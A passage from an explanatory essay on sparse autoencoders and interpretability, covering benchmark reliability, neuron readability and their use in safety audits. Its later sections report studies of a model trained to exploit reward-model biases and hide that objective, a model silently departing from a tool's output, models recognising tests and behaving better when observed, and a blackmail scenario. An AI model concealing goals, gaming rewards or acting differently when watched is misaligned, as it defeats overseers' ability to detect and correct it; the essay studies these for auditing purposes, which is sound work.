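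The Soft-Frozen Decoder is much less random than its name suggests. A direction of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start r can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is at right angles to r and training is free to choose it. The lengths work out because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the allowed directions have practically no chance of including any given feature exactly. But a latent can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with a feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The encoder is also free to learn, and interpretability scores depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder decides.

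The team also tried stricter limits. A minimum cosine of 0.95 caps the length of the learned part at 0.31, yet the scores were still 0.64 for probing and 0.68 for editing, which supports their point that the tests are too easy. The Frozen Encoder is a harder check on interpretability, because what its latents respond to really is random. Only about 30% of them scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5.

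Across two models, three layers and several baselines, fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. "Match" is therefore also too strong a word for the results as a whole. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a judgment of SAEs themselves.

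The tests are noisy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. On two of them, SAEs could score worse the longer they trained. On the single-latent probing test that Korznikov and colleagues used, scores from two single runs must differ by about 0.035 to be reliably different, so a gap like 0.69 against 0.72 is hard to interpret. The most reliable measure was a probing test based on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, but even it did not separate variants of the same design well. Auto-interpretability scores were fairly repeatable, but Chanin could not check them against known features because artificial activations come with no text to describe.

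### Do SAEs agree with each other?

If latents correspond to real units of a model, SAEs trained separately on that model should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learned substantially different latents. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* reports that how strongly latents activate often varies between training runs, even where their directions are fairly stable.

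Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of Gemma's activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. By a strict standard, 2% of latents matched those of the 500-million-token SAE after 5 million tokens of training, and 29% after 50 million. Many benchmark scores were already close to that SAE's scores at 5 million tokens, so they are weak evidence of whether another SAE would find the same latents.

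Peng, Kleinberg and Garg give a more hopeful account in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026). They assume that each activation is a sum of a few features, which are directions from one fixed list. They prove that if the inputs contain enough different combinations of features, the features are "atomic", in the sense that any shorter list that describes every activation exactly needs at least twice as many features for some activations.

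A real SAE is usually too small to hold the whole list. Peng and colleagues prove that an SAE with m latents will still recover feature i if the feature is common enough:

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

Here pᵢ is how often the feature is active, T(m) is the combined frequency of all features outside the m most common, and C is a constant. As the SAE grows, T(m) shrinks and rarer features pass the threshold. The proof requires a suitable L0, an SAE close to the best possible for its size, and features that sometimes occur without each other. On this theory, a small SAE might merge French and legal language into one latent, but a large one should separate them if the training text also includes French novels and English contracts.

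To test this, the team trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE. When two SAEs were trained on different data, 26–59% of their directions matched. The figure was at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions of variation.

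The theory also predicts that feature splitting will reverse as SAEs get larger. In one case, a small SAE had a latent for words beginning with "a". Medium-sized SAEs had latents for specific beginnings such as "ab" and "ap" but no good general one, and in the largest SAEs the general latent returned alongside the specific ones. Letting the smaller SAEs use more latents at once removed this gap, so too low an L0 (the number of latents active at once) may cause much of the splitting that earlier studies reported.

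These results are the best evidence so far that larger SAEs converge on shared features. But they come from embedding models, which are a special case, and Peng and colleagues leave the activations that pass between a language model's layers for later work. Agreement between SAEs also doesn't show that the model uses the features. SAEs trained on a random network might match too, since they would all find latents for the same common words. Comparing the match rates with those from an untrained embedding model would help settle this.

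### Are neurons readable after all?

The same month, Goodfire published Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, whose argument, if correct, would remove the main reason for using SAEs. Cammarata's "working hypothesis" is that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that ordinary neurons are the units to study. Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main function.

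This result is much higher than in the one-layer study of 2023, in which the median neuron scored 0 for interpretability. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models, and argues that many meanings that seem unrelated develop from one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Whether that counts as one job is a matter of judgment, and Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on such judgments and on how many weak activations one counts.

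A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen groups to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

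Random text is an easy comparison, but the team also tested whether descriptions captured what neurons do for the model. They removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. That is better evidence than a high auto-interpretability score, because it depends on the model's output. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

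Goodfire has a commercial interest in this claim too, since its work would be more promising if models were easy to read. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire in 2026 about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire has also changed its position. Its chief executive discussed breakthroughs in resolving superposition with SAEs in an earlier podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*.

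Some support comes from outside the company. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, though it could still mean different things in different contexts. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking program and for the author of a Gospel, so its output is easy to name even though the texts that activate it look unrelated.

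Even if neurons were readable, SAEs would not be redundant everywhere. Researchers often train SAEs on the running total that a model passes from layer to layer, and the numbers in that total are not neurons.

The number of neurons may be a more serious problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, reports how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its loss from rising more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron has a clear description, a person can't read that many to understand a single token. The group had not yet tested whether the descriptions are accurate, but it plans a labelling study of Cammarata's 90% figure.

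## Safety audits and whether alignment needs interpretability

SAEs could be useful even if their latents are only rough guesses at a model's features, because they may reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. Unlike linear probes, SAEs need no labelled examples, so researchers can check which latents are active while a model behaves oddly. Google DeepMind's interpretability team still accepted this argument in December 2025, nine months after cutting back its SAE research. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls SAEs "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery", although it recommends building a dataset when researchers already know what they want to study.

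### A model with a hidden objective

Anthropic researchers led by Marks tested this kind of discovery in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model a bad objective and asked other researchers, who did not know the objective, to find it.

The objective was to exploit the scores given by reward models. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second network that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. The team first trained the chatbot on invented documents about a fictional Oxford University paper, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others were dangerous, such as an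 aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The team then trained the chatbot to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that several teams of auditors found the problem and that some made good use of interpretability tools. But Marks noted that a simpler method, semantic search, which looks for documents by meaning instead of exact wording, also worked well as a baseline. An auditor with access to the training data could search them for anything suspicious and come across the Oxford paper. Marks concluded that training data are easier to understand without interpretability than the team had realised.

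Later experiments at Anthropic that used AI agents as auditors raised more doubts about what the SAEs had contributed. The agents succeeded when they had an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed when the SAE's training data left those documents out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that SAEs may therefore act as a complicated form of semantic search. A company auditing its own model has the training data, but it can also search them directly. Neither approach helps much if the harmful data are very rare or if the problem has no identifiable source in the data.

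### Putting activations into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, also at Anthropic, developed a method that does not depend on a fixed list of latents. Kantamneni, who had led the study of SAE probes on 113 datasets, was one of three joint first authors, and Marks was a co-author.

Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbaliser V takes an activation x and writes a short text t about it. The reconstructor R sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation:

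t = V(x)

x̂ = R(t)

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

An SAE's loss includes the same squared error, but an SAE can describe an activation only by assigning strengths to its latents, whereas an NLA can use any text of up to about 500 tokens.

Nothing in the loss requires the text to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text did become garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries of ordinary texts, in which Claude Opus 4.5 had guessed what a language model would be paying attention to. After this stage the reconstructions accounted for 30–40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the verbaliser for texts that led to good reconstructions, raised this to 60–80%. Paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French lowered the figure only slightly, so there is little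 sign of a private code.

The team used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the NLA's texts mentioned Russian even before the prompt reached the word "vodka", the most obvious clue. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not. A probe tests for a concept chosen in advance, and it is hard to see which concept would have led them to this discovery.

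In another case, the model used a rigged tool that returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA's texts suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. To check, the team drew an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE latent contributes to a particular output. Latents for "ends in 91" were active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed a latent for "ends in 92" that was active on the tool's result. SAEs thus independently supported an explanation from the newer method.

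### Signs that a model recognises a test

Auditors also want to know whether a model has recognised a test, because it may behave better in tests than elsewhere. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports signs of this on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the figure was 16%, although Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. In ordinary conversations on claude.ai, it was below 1%.

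For these percentages, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each conversation and counted the conversation if the NLA's text for any of them mentioned a test, so the figures do not measure how often the model thought it was in a test. If one text in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, about 5% of conversations would count, because 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ is about 0.05. The low figure for ordinary conversations suggests that mistakes are rarer than that, so the difference between ordinary conversations and the coding benchmark is probably real. In another test, which gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA flagged fewer conversations than the model's own written reasoning did.

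To check whether the NLA was detecting that the model recognised a test, the team rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more like ordinary requests. The NLA's rate fell or stayed the same in every case, though several of the changes were small enough to be chance. Adding a direction for "this is a test" to the model's activations raised the rate, and subtracting it lowered the rate. The rate therefore seems to rise and fall with the model's recognition of a test, but it can't give the probability that a model has recognised one.

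The bigger problem is that some of the verbaliser's output is made up. One output included the claim that the prompt contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not there. Researchers can catch such errors by reading the prompt, but they cannot check claims about the model's reasoning in a similar way. False claims were usually related to the topic of the text. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true, so the team looks for recurring themes in the output. SAEs and linear probes are less likely to produce fabrications because they only perform simple calculations on an activation, whereas a verbaliser's output can include guesses.

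### NLAs and SAEs in the same audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the model with the hidden objective. They trained an NLA and an SAE on its activations at the same layer, using general data without the Oxford documents. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, it had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting biases in reward models, not just find a few odd habits.

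Anthropic reports that with an NLA but no access to the training data, the auditor won 12–15% of the time. Without an NLA, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test. They had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that linked them. This failure is more serious than losing to a linear probe on labelled data, because the auditor had no labels and was looking for something unexpected, the situation in which SAEs were supposed to have an advantage.

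However, the NLA's two models began as copies of the model under investigation, so they had already learned the contents of the Oxford paper. The verbaliser might have been repeating that information instead of reading the activation. But NLAs trained at a later layer presumably started with the same knowledge, and they mentioned specific biases without mentioning reward models, so the activation seems to have made a difference. In a real audit, any company would have the same advantage of starting from a copy of its own model.

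The NLA did not help when the auditor could search only the early training data, because the auditor usually found the Oxford documents there almost at once. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the auditor discovered. Anthropic developed the method and ran the comparison on its own models, so tests by others would be valuable.

The forum writer testingthewaters (2026) suggests in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that, in such tests, an explanation should predict a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Some of the NLA evidence would not meet this standard. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a language model with the full prompt would probably do well on the tasks they used to measure how informative the texts were. The audit is better evidence, because the prompts did not reveal the motive.

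### What the companies still use

Anthropic has kept using SAEs alongside newer methods. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, lists SAE features among the tools for investigating the model's behaviour. Other tools on the list are attribution graphs and activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about activations. Anthropic also trained an SAE on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary, lists "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion" among that SAE's latents. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presented early work on a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE.

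One reason to keep SAEs is that they use less compute than NLAs. An NLA writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes, and the team considers it impractical to run one on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. SAEs and linear probes use little enough compute that they might work for large-scale monitoring.

Google DeepMind's team moved further away from SAEs. It now recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, linear probes and reading a model's written reasoning, and developing more complex ones only if those fail. The team thinks it learned little from measuring reconstruction error and sparsity in 2024, and much more from tasks with a clear result.

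Its main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions) had fallen to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of testing from its activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They found the best direction by comparing activations on a pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not produce a better one. The audit shows that access to a model's internals can repair a purely behavioural test, even when researchers understand very little about how the model works.

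### How necessary is interpretability?

Discussions of SAEs often mix three claims:

- SAEs recover a model's real concepts.
- Interpretability tools beat simpler methods at useful tasks.
- Alignment, meaning getting AI systems to act as people intend, cannot succeed without interpretability.

Amodei comes close to saying that alignment needs interpretability. A deceptive model can give whatever answers its developers want, so Amodei compares relying on its behaviour to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. Amodei's essay calls for an "MRI for AI" that would reveal a wide range of problems, and predicts one within five to ten years. Amodei thinks it would be basically unacceptable to deploy very powerful AI in total ignorance of how it works, but also that every advance in interpretability helps. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most problems reliably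 by 2027. In its own test in May 2026, auditors with NLAs but no access to the training data missed the hidden motive at least 85% of the time.

Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda argues that this view holds interpretability to a lower standard than its rivals. Models can fake their behaviour, but tools for reading their internals have errors too, and failing to find deception does not prove that there is none. Nanda doubts that any current approach could give something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe caused by an AI far more intelligent than people. (The post originally presented itself as a reply to Amodei, but Nanda later added that Amodei had not explicitly made the stronger claim.)

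Nanda still wants interpretability as one safeguard among several, because its mistakes may differ from those of other methods. Suppose a monitor of a model's outputs misses 10% of deceptive plans and a linear probe misses 20%. Together they miss only 2% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if the probe misses every plan that the monitor misses. The benefit of adding the probe therefore depends on how much the mistakes overlap, as well as on how accurate each method is. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described becoming "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and work.

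Marks expects even vague, approximate interpretability to be useful, and doubts that a complete account would be worth much more. Marks estimates that only about 35% of the value lies in finding unexpected problems. More of it lies in cases where people know what they are worried about but can't collect data that isolate it. For example, one model might output its best estimate of the truth, while another outputs its prediction of what its trainer believes. If the trainer is right about every example in the training data, both models give the same answers there, so checking those answers against the labels can't distinguish the models, but a tool that shows how each model arrives at its answer might.

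Marks's team had tried something similar with a classifier that guessed people's occupations from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They used SAE latents to remove the gender information, without any data labelled by gender. But deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, and Marks accepts that this makes the result less impressive. Someone replying to Marks doubted that such cases would arise in practice if people put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

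Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott reject the attempt to explain models through their smallest parts. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they compare it to predicting the weather by following every molecule. A large model takes up terabytes, so they doubt that a description short enough for a person to understand could capture its behaviour. Any summary would leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

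This is a good argument against expecting a complete explanation, but a weaker one against seeking partial explanations. For example, one sentence can describe the faulty translations behind Claude's Russian answers, even though Claude itself is enormous. Hendrycks and Hiscott also favour working with a model's internals, through representation engineering, which finds and changes patterns across many neurons, for instance to make a model more honest. When they write that safety does not need "mechanistic understanding", they mean a step-by-step account of the model's parts.

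### What the failures of SAEs imply

The evidence against SAEs does not show whether alignment needs interpretability. If it does, the failure of one method is a setback that leaves the need in place. Other methods may do better, as NLAs did in the hidden-objective audit. Success would not have settled the question either, because developers might have other ways to make models safe even if a perfect SAE made them much easier to understand.

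Comparisons on useful tasks are more relevant. Marks counts SAEs' losses to simpler methods against interpretability in general, which is reasonable for the tasks in those comparisons. But researchers usually choose tasks with known answers so that they can score the results. Interpretability would be most needed where nobody knows the answers and the model has learned to behave well when observed. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 comes closer to that situation, and the behavioural tests did fail there. They may have been fixable, though, since more realistic prompts also seemed to make Opus 4.6 less likely to recognise a test.

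The failures of SAEs weaken any plan that depends on enumerative safety, because a list of latents with gaps and misleading labels can't show that a model has no dangerous features. In the discussion under Nanda's post, one reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be deceptive. Another replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that they address. Another reply was that an SAE's reconstruction can carry information that the latents' labels omit, such as exactly how strongly each latent activates. Running only the "understood" part could then bring the unknown behaviour back in.

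NLAs do not rescue this plan, because their reconstructions also leave 20–40% of the variance unexplained and their texts contain false claims.

Linear probes can still monitor a model for a single known danger. Their success shows that a very simple classifier can extract information about harmful requests and other dangers from a model's activations. Marks would not count a probe as interpretability when people use it only as a classifier and ignore its direction, but even then it requires access to the model's internals. A probe for harmful requests draws one boundary through activation space, but it doesn't show which of the model's own features account for that boundary, how the model uses them, or what else the activation contains.
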